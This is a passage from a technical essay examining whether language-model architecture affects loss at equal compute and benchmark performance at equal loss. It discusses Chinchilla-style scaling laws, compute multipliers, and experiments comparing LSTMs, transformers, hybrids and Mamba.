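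Like universal approximation, these results concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. The steps also take time and compute that a model able to track state internally doesn't need, and much of the training text leaves them out. A web page may show a program followed directly by its output, and the model has to predict that output in one pass. If one token in 2,000 required more state tracking than a network's depth allows, and the network had an excess loss of 2 nats on each such token, its average loss would stay at least 0.001 nats above the entropy of the text however much data it saw.

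Architectures still differ in power when models write out intermediate steps. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 result that, under mild complexity assumptions, recurrent models become strictly more powerful when they write out steps but remain exponentially weaker on algorithmic problems than transformers that do the same. A transformer can look back at any step it has written, while a recurrent model must store whatever it will need from those steps in a state of fixed size.

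between the transformer and the hybrid, though I chose the numbers only for illustration.

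## Scaling experiments: loss at equal compute

The theorems about unlimited data don't give a realistic rate of learning, so researchers measure it. They train models of several sizes on the same data and fit a curve of loss against compute for each architecture. If the equal-compute version of the claim were true, all the curves would coincide. Many researchers hold the weaker view that a better architecture lowers the curve but doesn't make it steeper. Such an architecture would save the same fraction of compute at every scale, whereas one with a steeper curve would save a larger fraction as compute grows.

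### From a scaling law to a compute multiplier

The usual formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it in 2022 in their work on the language model Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

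Training takes about six operations per weight per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So $C\approx 6ND$, and a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. The best split satisfies $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}=\beta B/D^{\beta}$. Substituting it back leaves a law with a single term above the floor:

$$L(C)=E+K\,C^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

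With $\alpha=\beta=0.22$, for example, $\gamma$ is 0.11.

Now take two architectures, X and Y, with the same floor. X reaches some loss with a budget of $C$, and Y needs $mC$ to reach it, where $m$ is the compute multiplier. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$K_Y\,(mC)^{-\gamma_Y}=K_X\,C^{-\gamma_X}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(C)=\left(\frac{K_Y}{K_X}\right)^{1/\gamma_Y}C^{\,\gamma_X/\gamma_Y-1}.$$

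If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the multiplier is constant. Suppose that $\gamma=0.11$ and that Y's excess loss is 5% higher than X's at every budget. Then $m=1.05^{1/0.11}\approx1.56$, so Y always needs 56% more compute. Small exponents turn small differences in loss into large differences in cost. In terms of the original coefficients, the multiplier is

$$m=\left(\frac{A_Y}{A_X}\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{B_Y}{B_X}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

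which means that an architecture can save compute by making better use of its weights, of its data, or of both.

If the exponents differ, the multiplier $m$ depends on the compute budget. Let $\gamma_X=0.110$ and $\gamma_Y=0.105$, and let the two architectures tie at $10^{18}$ operations. Then $m=(C/10^{18})^{1/21}$. Y needs about 1.25 times the compute to match X at $10^{20}$ operations and 2.15 times at $10^{25}$. A difference of 0.005 in the exponent is hard to see on a plot, but it roughly doubles the compute Y needs at the scale of a large modern training run.

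Both calculations assume that the architectures share a floor. If Y's floor is higher, no budget will bring Y below it, and the multiplier goes to infinity as the target loss approaches Y's floor. Errors in the estimated floor also distort the exponent, because researchers find the exponent by subtracting the floor from each loss and fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. If X has a slightly lower floor than Y but the researchers subtract the same number from both, X will seem to have a steeper slope.

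### Early experiments

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured such curves for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), an early and broad study. They trained on subsets of large datasets, roughly doubling the size each time, and looked for the best model size on each subset. Error fell as a power of the number of training examples. The exponents ranged from −0.07 to −0.35 across applications, while most earlier theory had predicted −0.5 or −1. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the curve for an application but didn't change its steepness.

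This result is a major source of the view that architecture changes only the coefficients. But Hestness and colleagues varied the amount of data and adjusted the model size to match, so their exponent is closer to $\beta$ than to the compute exponent $\gamma$. The transformer was also only six months old at the time, and their translation model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with attention. LSTMs, a standard choice for language before transformers, are recurrent networks that update a fixed-size state one token at a time.

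Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) focused on transformers and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on web text and found that loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.050}$, a formula with no lower limit above zero. They described the effects of a transformer's width and depth as minimal. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But by their compute law, closing a 3% gap in loss takes $1.03^{1/0.050}\approx1.8$ times the compute.

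Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs. These predicted tokens early in a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where a model has more preceding text to use. The gap in average loss therefore depends on how long the passages are.

In vision, a gap between architectures later seemed to close. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers matched the average performance of ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, on five datasets with a quarter to half of the compute. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained NFNets, a different convolutional family, on a very large set of labeled images with budgets between 400 and 110,000 TPU core-hours. After further training on the ImageNet benchmark, the NFNets matched the accuracy others had reported for vision transformers with comparable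 budgets.

This is some evidence that convolution and attention are about equally efficient for images, as Betker's examples suggest, though it comes from comparing final accuracy with published figures rather than comparing losses in a controlled experiment. The results also count against the equal-compute version of the claim, which has to hold for ResNets as well as for the best convolutional network found so far. If ResNets need two to four times the compute of vision transformers, and NFNets need about the same compute as vision transformers, then two convolutional families differ by a factor of two to four. Some of that difference may come from training methods.

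### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a public collection of web text, and chose learning rates separately for each family. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the best losses at each budget:

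$$L_{\text{transformer}}-1.9=86.2\,C^{-0.093},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}-1.9=39.7\,C^{-0.067}.$$

The LSTM's smaller coefficient gives it no advantage in the fitted range, because the coefficient describes the curve at a budget of a single operation. By $10^{16}$ operations, where the fits begin, the LSTM is already well behind. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Given the exponents, this multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time the transformer's budget grows tenfold.

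Changes within the transformer family had much less effect. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, normalization method, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version.

A gap of 7.9 times is enough to refute the equal-compute version of the claim for this pair of architectures. It is less certain that the slopes differ. The models were tiny, and their losses of 4.4 to 5.3 nats are far above those of any useful language model. The LSTM had one layer, although a two-layer version did worse at every size tested. The LSTM's training sent error signals back through at most 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning longer connections, while the transformer could attend to earlier tokens across sequences of 128. But 128 tokens is a short passage, and Kaplan and colleagues'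 result suggests that longer passages would have favored the transformer more. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that it took years to find good ways to scale transformers, and that they found very little work on scaling LSTMs.

Extrapolation adds a lot more uncertainty. Training a 29-million-parameter model on 40 tokens per parameter takes roughly $2\times10^{17}$ operations. Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$, about 65,000 times as much, where they estimate that all the changes since the LSTM together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still passed through the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations, that factor would fall to 485 or rise to 35,860. The experiments therefore support a large and probably growing gap between architectures, but they don't establish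 how large it would be at a modern compute budget.

They are also consistent with the limit version. When Gundlach and colleagues let the floor vary, it came out close to 1.9 for the LSTM and for both transformers. But the models' losses were so far above the floor that they provide little information about it.

### Transformers against hybrids

Developers today are choosing between transformers and hybrids, and Merrill and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of the two alongside their 7-billion-parameter model. They trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, each at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. All three had the same data, optimizer settings and rule for batch sizes. At five points in each run, between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter, the researchers brought the learning rate down to zero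 and measured the average loss on 11 collections of text, which gave 35 losses per architecture.

They first fitted all five numbers in $L(N,D)$ separately for each architecture. The table shows the exponents with their 95% intervals.

| Architecture | $\alpha$ (model size) | $\beta$ (data) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.34) | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.30) |
| Hybrid | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) |
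| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.26) |

The exponents are statistically indistinguishable, but this is only weak evidence that architecture doesn't affect them. The intervals are so wide that even the pure Gated DeltaNet's estimate of $\alpha$, which is 27% below the transformer's, isn't significantly different. The true intervals may be wider still, because the statistical method treats all 35 losses as independent, although each run supplied five of them from the same random seed.

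To get sharper estimates, Merrill and colleagues then fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture and fitted only $E$, $A$ and $B$. The data coefficient $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid (80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0), and these intervals don't overlap. The size coefficient $A$ differed by only about 2%. If everything else were equal, a transformer would need about $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$ times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size to reach the same loss.

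In the same fit, however, the hybrid's floor was slightly higher, at 1.597 against 1.569. The intervals for the floors overlap, so this may be noise, but at 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens it cancels the hybrid's advantage in the other two terms. The fitted formulas then predict losses within about 0.002 nats of each other for the two architectures, so a reliable difference in one coefficient doesn't guarantee a difference in loss. The fit also can't be evidence for the weaker view, because fixing the exponents assumes it.

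The hybrid's lead is clearer in the fits with free exponents. At $10^{20}$ operations, its estimated loss is 0.04 to 0.10 nats lower than the transformer's. At $10^{22}$, beyond the range of the training runs, the projected losses are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the transformer's. To reach the same loss, the transformer is projected to need 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, but the interval at 70 billion runs from 0.7 to 5.8.

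The 7-billion-parameter run is more informative than these projections because it is an actual measurement at large scale. The 35% compute saving on web text mentioned earlier comes from this run, in which Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than its transformer counterpart, Olmo 3. At the end of training, average loss over the 11 collections was 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for the transformer. Each model had only one large run, the hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters to the transformer's 6.8 billion, and a few training settings differed, but the direction of the result agrees with the smaller experiments.

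The equal-compute version of the claim is therefore false for this pair, though the difference in loss is modest. At this scale, a difference of only 0.03 nats corresponds to using about a third less training compute.

### Designs that change the exponent

The best evidence against the weaker view comes from small modifications of the transformer. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) divided a transformer into an opening section, a core and a closing section, and tested two main changes.

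One is *model growth*, in which training starts with a shallower network that has two cores in a row. Between half and four-fifths of the way through training, the researchers copy the cores to make four, then train the copies separately. Most of the training therefore takes less compute than it would at full depth.

The other change, which they call a *boundary operator*, is even simpler. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running set of numbers for each token. As this running total grows, the contributions of later layers become small in comparison. The operator rescales the total to a standard size between sections and adds the output of the opening section back in:

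$$h\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{Norm}(h)+\alpha e ,$$

where $h$ is the running total, $e$ is the output of the opening section and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the exponent) sets how much of it to add. The operation costs almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues trained each design at seven or eight sizes, with budgets up to about $10^{20}$ operations, and measured how many times as much compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss. This multiplier rose from 1.30 at $10^{18}$ operations to 1.55 at $10^{20}$ for model growth combined with the boundary operator, and from 1.12 to 1.25 for the boundary operator alone. Other changes behaved as the weaker view predicts. A deeper, narrower transformer had a steady multiplier of about 1.08, and giving each core its own weights instead of sharing them saved a roughly constant fraction of compute.

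Model growth is partly a training method, because the network's depth changes during training. The boundary operator is a cleaner test of architecture, because the network that uses it has as many weights and uses as many operations as the standard transformer, and its design stays fixed throughout training.

Chen and colleagues suggest that such a small change affects the slope because larger models are also deeper. If the later layers of a deep network contribute little, deeper networks waste more of their compute, and a fix that puts those layers to use will save more at larger scales. They tested this by making models wider without making them deeper, and the advantage of the boundary operator stopped growing and became a constant factor. An exponent is therefore a property of a family of networks and the rule for enlarging them, not of a single network.

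Tuning can also change the measured slope. Chen and colleagues tuned the main settings separately for each design, including the learning rate, the number of tokens per parameter and the rule for lowering the learning rate in larger models. When they gave the boundary-operator network the standard transformer's settings instead, its loss rose by 0.0078 nats at one small size, and the improvement in the exponent disappeared. But keeping the learning rate the same at every size hurt the standard transformer more than the new designs, which exaggerated the new designs' advantage. A study that uses one recipe for every architecture, as Merrill and colleagues' did, could miss a real difference in slope or report a false one.

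To check that the trend continues, Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with growth on another dataset, at eight times the largest budget in their fits. Its loss was 0.03 nats lower than the curve had predicted, an error as large as the whole difference between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3. They put its multiplier at 1.8 and project 2.7 at $10^{25}$ operations. But the 1.8 compares a real model with an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer. If a standard transformer's loss had also been 0.03 nats below its forecast, the multiplier would be smaller.

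The floor is another source of uncertainty, because Chen and colleagues estimated it from the standard transformer and used that estimate for every design. If the boundary operator lowered the floor a little instead of steepening the curve, their method would still produce a higher exponent. The projection to $10^{25}$ operations depends on the floor, but the rising multipliers up to $10^{20}$ hardly do, because the researchers interpolated them between trained models.

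### Does the data set the exponent?

Both an argument and experiments support the weaker view. It holds that any sufficiently expressive architecture will follow a power law on natural data, and that the data determines the law's general shape while the architecture affects its coefficients.

One version of the argument starts from the covariance matrix of a dataset, which records how its features vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are uncorrelated directions of variation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. In natural data, a few directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of others captures increasingly fine detail. Suppose the $k$-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, where $a$ is a property of the data.

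For linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations, one can prove that training picks up the directions with the largest eigenvalues first, at speeds proportional to the eigenvalues. The $k$-th direction therefore takes an amount of training proportional to $k^{1+a}$. If $v$ is the overall speed at which an architecture learns, then after $D$ tokens it has learned a number of directions $n$ proportional to $(vD)^{1/(1+a)}$. The loss that remains is the variation in all the directions it hasn't learned:

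$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+a)}\approx\frac{n^{-a}}{a}\;\propto\;(vD)^{-a/(1+a)} .$$

The exponent, $a/(1+a)$, depends only on the data. The architecture affects only the coefficient, through $v$. An architecture that learns twice as fast needs half as many tokens to reach any given loss. Real language models are nonlinear, so for them this result is a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

The same exponent appears in two models of learning that don't use covariance. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives it for a deliberately simple learner facing items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, the power law that describes word frequencies. The paper acknowledges that the relation may be an artifact of the model, which is "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. Merrill and colleagues build on a theory in which language modeling consists of many separate tasks, some common and some rare,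 and a model learns each task after seeing enough examples of it.

They add architecture to that theory by supposing that each design can't properly express some fraction of the tasks. It may still approximate them, but with more data or more weights. As an invented example, let $a=0.25$, so that the data exponent is 0.2, and suppose that 5% of tasks take 1,000 times as many examples as they would in a design that can express them. The data coefficient then rises by a factor of

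$$0.95+0.05\times1000^{0.2}\approx1.15 ,$$

and the exponent stays at 0.2. A modest gap in expressive power could thus produce a difference like the 13% that Merrill and colleagues measured in $B$. One of their own experiments fits the theory poorly, as they acknowledge. Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues is probably less expressive than the version with them, but the two scaled almost identically.

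Both arguments assume that an architecture's weaknesses affect common and rare patterns equally. The covariance argument uses one speed $v$ for every direction, and Merrill and colleagues assume that a rare task is no more likely to be inexpressible than a common one. Without this assumption, architecture can change the exponent. If an architecture's speed on the $k$-th direction falls as $k^{-\delta}$, learning that direction takes training proportional to $k^{1+a+\delta}$, and the exponent becomes $a/(1+a+\delta)$. With $a=\delta=0.25$, it drops from 0.20 to 0.17. This may happen with LSTMs, which are weakest on tokens that depend on connections across long stretches of text. Those connections are plausibly among the finer details that models learn late.

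The next table gives the measured compute exponents and the growth in the multiplier that they imply.

| Comparison | Exponents | Growth in the multiplier per tenfold compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and LSTM | 0.093 and 0.067 | 2.4 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Modern and "retro" transformer | 0.093 and 0.089 | 1.11 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Transformer with growth and boundary operator, and standard transformer | 0.1168 and 0.1113 | 1.12 times | Chen and colleagues |

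Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between their two transformers as negligible, but Chen and colleagues say that a difference of almost the same relative size changes the exponent and overturns conventional wisdom. They therefore disagree partly about how large a difference must be to matter. An extra 11% or 12% for each tenfold increase in compute is barely visible within one small study, but over seven such increases it roughly doubles the multiplier.

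The same experiments allow a rough comparison with the effect of data. When Chen and colleagues switched from FineWeb, a large web crawl, to FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational text, the standard transformer's exponent fell from 0.1113 to 0.1095. That is about a third of the change they got from model growth and the boundary operator. Larger changes in data probably have larger effects. Gundlach and colleagues contrast their transformer exponent of 0.093 with the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found using different data and a different tokenizer. This difference is larger than the one between transformers and LSTMs, but the models in the two studies also differed greatly in size, so data may not explain all of it.

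Chen and colleagues improved the standard transformer's scaling exponent by adding one operation that takes little compute. A defender of the weaker view can exclude LSTMs as not expressive enough, but the standard transformer is the usual example of an architecture that is. If their result holds at larger scales, the weaker view is a good rule of thumb about most modifications people have tried, but not a law.

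## Benchmark scores of different architectures at equal loss

A better architecture reaches a given loss with less compute. The equal-loss version of the claim implies that once two architectures reach the same loss on the same data, the resulting models are equally good at everything else. The worst-case bound derived earlier doesn't guarantee this. This section covers the weakest form of the equal-loss version, which requires only equal average results on standard benchmarks.

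### Loss-to-loss curves

Researchers test this by plotting a model's loss on general text on the horizontal axis and its loss on something else, such as the correct answers to a set of exam questions, on the vertical axis. Each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Both losses fall as training continues, so the points form a curve.

The graph plots loss on the test against loss on general text, and it doesn't show compute. An architecture that learns faster reaches each point with less compute, but it follows the same curve as a slower one if the equal-loss version of the claim is true. If a new architecture produces a different curve, models with equal loss on general text have different losses on the test, and the equal-loss version is false for that test.

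The method comes from research on image classifiers by Taori and colleagues (2020), Miller and colleagues (2021) and Fang and colleagues (2022). According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, these studies found that a model's accuracy on familiar kinds of images strongly predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Most changes to the model or its training did not affect this relationship, but more diverse training data improved accuracy on unfamiliar images.

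For language models, Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted curves of the form

$$L_{\text{test}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}} .$$

$E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given corpus could reach on the text and on the test. The researchers estimated these from ordinary scaling laws and then fitted $K$ and $\kappa$, which set the height and bend of the curve. In an invented example with $K=1.5$, $\kappa=0.9$, $E_{\text{text}}=2.0$ and $E_{\text{test}}=3.0$, a model with a text loss of 2.9 has a test loss of 4.36. Reducing its text loss to 2.5 reduces its test loss to 3.80.

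### The effects of data and architecture on the curve

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints, with 200 to 800 for each curve they fitted. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, all with up to about 420 million parameters. The three training corpora were FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. The Pile mixes web pages with books, code and academic papers. They also used published Llama, GPT and Mamba models. The largest was a GPT model with 20 billion parameters, and the largest Mamba model had 2.8 billion.

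Training every combination of corpus, tokenizer and architecture would have been too expensive, so the study measured the effect of each one by comparing models that matched in the other two. The tests were nine sets of questions about science, common sense and other subjects.

Changing the training data moved the curve far more than changing the architecture did. The researchers measured the area between fitted curves over a range of 0 to 2 bits per byte, a unit of loss that allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. The area was 0.22 for a change of data and 0.02 for a change of architecture, or average gaps of 0.11 and 0.01 bits per byte across the range. Changes to model size, context length and optimizer settings also gave areas of 0.02, so replacing a transformer with Mamba had no more effect than those changes.

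This is the best direct evidence for the equal-loss version, but the paper describes architecture as having "limited impact", which still allows for some effect. If a token averages four or five bytes, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 nats per token. The final losses of Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 differed by the same amount, which corresponded to about a third of the training compute. The curves also average over several tests, which can hide differences on individual ones.

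### Pairs of models with the same loss

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list six pairs of Llama and Mamba models of nearly equal size. Both models in each pair were trained on about 8 billion tokens from the same corpus. The table shows each model's loss on that corpus, its loss on ARC-Easy (school science questions), and its average loss over five tests, including ARC-Easy. The test losses are measured on the correct answers, so lower is better.

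| Training corpus | Approximate size | Loss on that corpus | ARC-Easy: Llama | ARC-Easy: Mamba | Five tests: Llama | Five tests: Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 420M | 2.90 for both | 5.73 | 5.27 | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 420M | 2.75 for both | 5.96 | 6.07 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 420M | 3.17 for both | 6.25 | 6.34 | 4.78 | 4.75 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 365M | 2.98 for both | 5.78 | 5.42 | 4.36 | 4.18 |
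| The Pile | 365M | 2.82 to 2.83 | 6.56 | 6.35 | 5.02 | 4.93 |
| C4 | 365M | 3.25 to 3.27 | 6.33 | 6.66 | 4.92 | 4.97 |

The averages mostly agree to within 0.1 nats, as the equal-loss version of the claim predicts. The first pair, however, has the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, 2.90, but differs by 0.46 on ARC-Easy. Since $e^{0.46}\approx1.6$, Mamba gave the tokens of the correct answers a probability about 1.6 times as high as Llama did. Training the larger Llama on the Pile instead of FineWeb-Edu raises its ARC-Easy loss by 0.23, and training it on C4 raises it by 0.52. For the larger Mamba, the same changes raise the loss by 0.80 and 1.07. The 0.46 gap between the architectures is larger than the first of these four effects of data and smaller than the other three.

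Mamba also leads on ARC-Easy in the smaller FineWeb-Edu pair, but Llama leads in both C4 pairs and the larger Pile pair, so Mamba isn't better at science questions in general. The researchers don't report how much these losses vary between random seeds, so the differences may be noise. The better architecture may also depend on the corpus. This has weak support, because within FineWeb-Edu and within C4, the same architecture leads at both sizes.

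On other tests, data affects the loss far more than architecture does. The larger Llama has a loss of 2.24 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, after training on FineWeb-Edu and 4.46 after training on the Pile. The corresponding Mamba models are within 0.10 of these figures. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, the two architectures' losses never differ by more than 0.03.

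The two architectures differ more consistently on unfamiliar text than on ARC-Easy, where the sign of the gap varies. In all four pairs trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4, Llama has a lower loss on the Pile than Mamba, by 0.08 to 0.17 nats. In the first pair, Llama's loss is 3.89 and Mamba's is 4.02. Models with equal loss on the text they trained on therefore don't necessarily have equal loss on other text. Four pairs are too few to show that Llama generally does better on unfamiliar text.

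### How general the result is

The models the researchers trained themselves were small, and more than half of their parameters were outside the layers that differ between the architectures. A Llama with 12 layers had 416 million parameters and one with 4 layers had 314 million, so each layer had about 13 million and all 12 had about 153 million. The other 263 million or so convert tokens into numbers and back, in the same way in both. The published models extend the comparison to larger sizes, but all the Mamba models among them were trained on the Pile.

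The range of architectures was also narrow. Llama and GPT are both transformers, so Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 were the only alternatives tested. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures are unlikely to behave very differently because these are the dominant designs. That argument is weaker now that developers have adopted hybrids and Gated DeltaNet, which the study didn't include. The benchmarks also mostly use short questions, so they wouldn't reveal linear models' difficulty retrieving facts from long texts.

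Another limitation is that equal test loss doesn't imply equal accuracy. Suppose two models each assign a 20% probability to the correct answer to a question, so their losses on that answer are identical. If the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 15% in one model and 25% in the other, only the first model gets the question right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose loss because accuracy is noisier, and their formula fits even where accuracy shows no learning. For example, the loss of a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu followed a smooth curve on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

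The study also mentions two possible exceptions. Some published Llama models with 1.7 billion parameters were clearly off the curve of the researchers' own Llama models, even though both groups had the same training corpus. The published models use weight tying, meaning that the same table of numbers converts tokens into the network's internal representation and that representation back into predictions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but didn't test it, and the two groups also differed in other ways. If weight tying is the cause, a small architectural choice shifts the curve more than replacing attention with Mamba does.

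The second exception is a form of model growth, a training method that deepens a network during training by copying its layers. Saunshi and colleagues (2024), whose result Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite, found that this method changed how loss translated into test accuracy. The model growth that Chen and colleagues used could therefore improve benchmark scores more or less than its effect on loss suggests.

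Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the architectures have similar inductive biases, but they call it "an intriguing open question" whether the models also behave similarly. Two models on the same curve have about the same average loss on a test, but they could still get different questions right.

### Tests that loss predicts poorly

Loss-to-loss curves are smooth partly because both axes measure loss. The relationship is often much less regular when researchers plot benchmark scores instead. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether performance followed

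$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b,$$

where $x$ is the loss on a validation corpus, or some similarly simple formula. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed a close fit. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse as loss improved, rose and fell, varied noisily or showed no trend.

This doesn't refute the equal-loss version, because two architectures could follow the same irregular curve. Lourie and colleagues weren't testing architecture, and they note that earlier studies found similar scores for models with equal loss but different sizes and token counts. But the irregularity makes the equal-loss version harder to test. When scores jump at a particular loss, a slight difference in loss can put one model before the jump and the other after it. And a test whose scores show no trend with loss may give two models the same score only because it doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones.

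The comparison also depends on the corpus used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection of text. The two groups followed the same curve of HellaSwag score against loss when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored better at the same loss when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring loss on the code instead of C4 reversed which training corpus looked better.

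Their example concerns training data, but the same problem affects comparisons between architectures. The first Llama and Mamba pair has equal loss on FineWeb-Edu but unequal loss on the Pile. A researcher who matched the two architectures by loss on the Pile would have to pair that Llama with a better-trained Mamba, which would probably make Mamba's advantage on ARC-Easy look even larger. The equal-loss version therefore has to specify the text on which the losses are equal, and the natural choice is held-out text from the training corpus.

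The way a test is run can also change the trend. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with loss in the study by Gadre and colleagues but improved steadily in a later study, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the later study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. Evidence for or against the equal-loss version is therefore specific to a benchmark and how researchers run it.

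### Olmo Hybrid and MMLU

A large-scale comparison suggests that changing the architecture can alter a benchmark score at equal loss. Olmo Hybrid matched the final web-text loss of Olmo 3, a transformer, with 35% fewer tokens, but Merrill and colleagues report that it matched Olmo 3's final MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer.

The hybrid matched Olmo 3's final MMLU accuracy after training on 51% as many tokens as Olmo 3's full run, but it took 65% as many to match Olmo 3's final loss. If loss alone determined MMLU accuracy, the two percentages would be the same. The hybrid's accuracy presumably kept rising between those two points, so at equal loss it had the higher MMLU score.

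The scaling law that Merrill and colleagues fitted gives a rough estimate of this effect. Its data term for the hybrid is $81.72\,D^{-0.219}$, which falls by only about 0.008 nats between those two points. So the hybrid could match Olmo 3 on MMLU with a loss roughly 0.01 nats higher. The estimate is rough because the formula describes average loss over 11 text collections, for checkpoints whose learning rate had fallen to zero.

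A departure this small from the equal-loss version would be easy to miss on a loss-to-loss graph, and it is no larger than the architecture shift that Mayilvahanan and colleagues call limited. But it reduces the tokens needed from $0.65D$ to $0.51D$, a further saving of 22%, because large models improve so slowly with more data.

The effect also varies between benchmarks. On six others, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's final performance with 19% to 58% fewer tokens. On the benchmark with the 19% saving, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss before it reached Olmo 3's score, so it was probably worse there at equal loss. Its advantage on MMLU therefore doesn't mean that hybrids generally score higher at the same loss.

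At the end of the main training run, the hybrid had the lower average loss but did not score higher in every category. It led by 3.7 points on math and 3.4 on multiple-choice science questions, but trailed by 2.5 on code and 1.7 on questions that require a written answer. After further training on selected data, it led in all four categories, so its deficits on code and written answers were not permanent weaknesses of the architecture.

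All these figures come from one pair of runs, and the two runs didn't use the same data. Olmo Hybrid trained on an improved mix prepared for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on an earlier one. The better mix could explain some or all of the extra MMLU accuracy, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the data moves the curve much more than changing the architecture does. Merrill and colleagues report similar trends early in training when they gave the hybrid the older mix, but they didn't complete a full run with it.

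The two runs had slightly different settings, including different learning-rate schedules. The schedules matter because the comparison is between a hybrid checkpoint from the middle of training and a finished transformer. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of a run usually improves both loss and benchmark scores, but it may not improve them equally. Without a second pair of runs, there is no way to tell how much the token savings would vary by chance.

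The smaller experiments by Merrill and colleagues trained every architecture on identical data, and their results were closer to what the equal-loss version predicts. At the largest size, about 1 billion parameters, the transformer averaged 0.682 bits per byte on a set of benchmark answers and the pure Gated DeltaNet averaged 0.677. The transformer was ahead by 0.002 on math, while the Gated DeltaNet was ahead by 0.007 on code and 0.012 on question answering. These differences may be noise, because changing minor details of the Gated DeltaNet layer also produced differences of around 0.01.

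### Equal loss before further training

After a language model's main training run, developers usually train it further on instructions, worked solutions and human preferences before releasing it. Two models with the same loss could respond differently to this further training, even if their benchmark scores were equal before it.

Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can happen. In one experiment, models learned to fill in missing words in sentences generated by a random grammar. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify hidden grammatical categories. The next table compares three models on two such tasks.

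| Model | Loss | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
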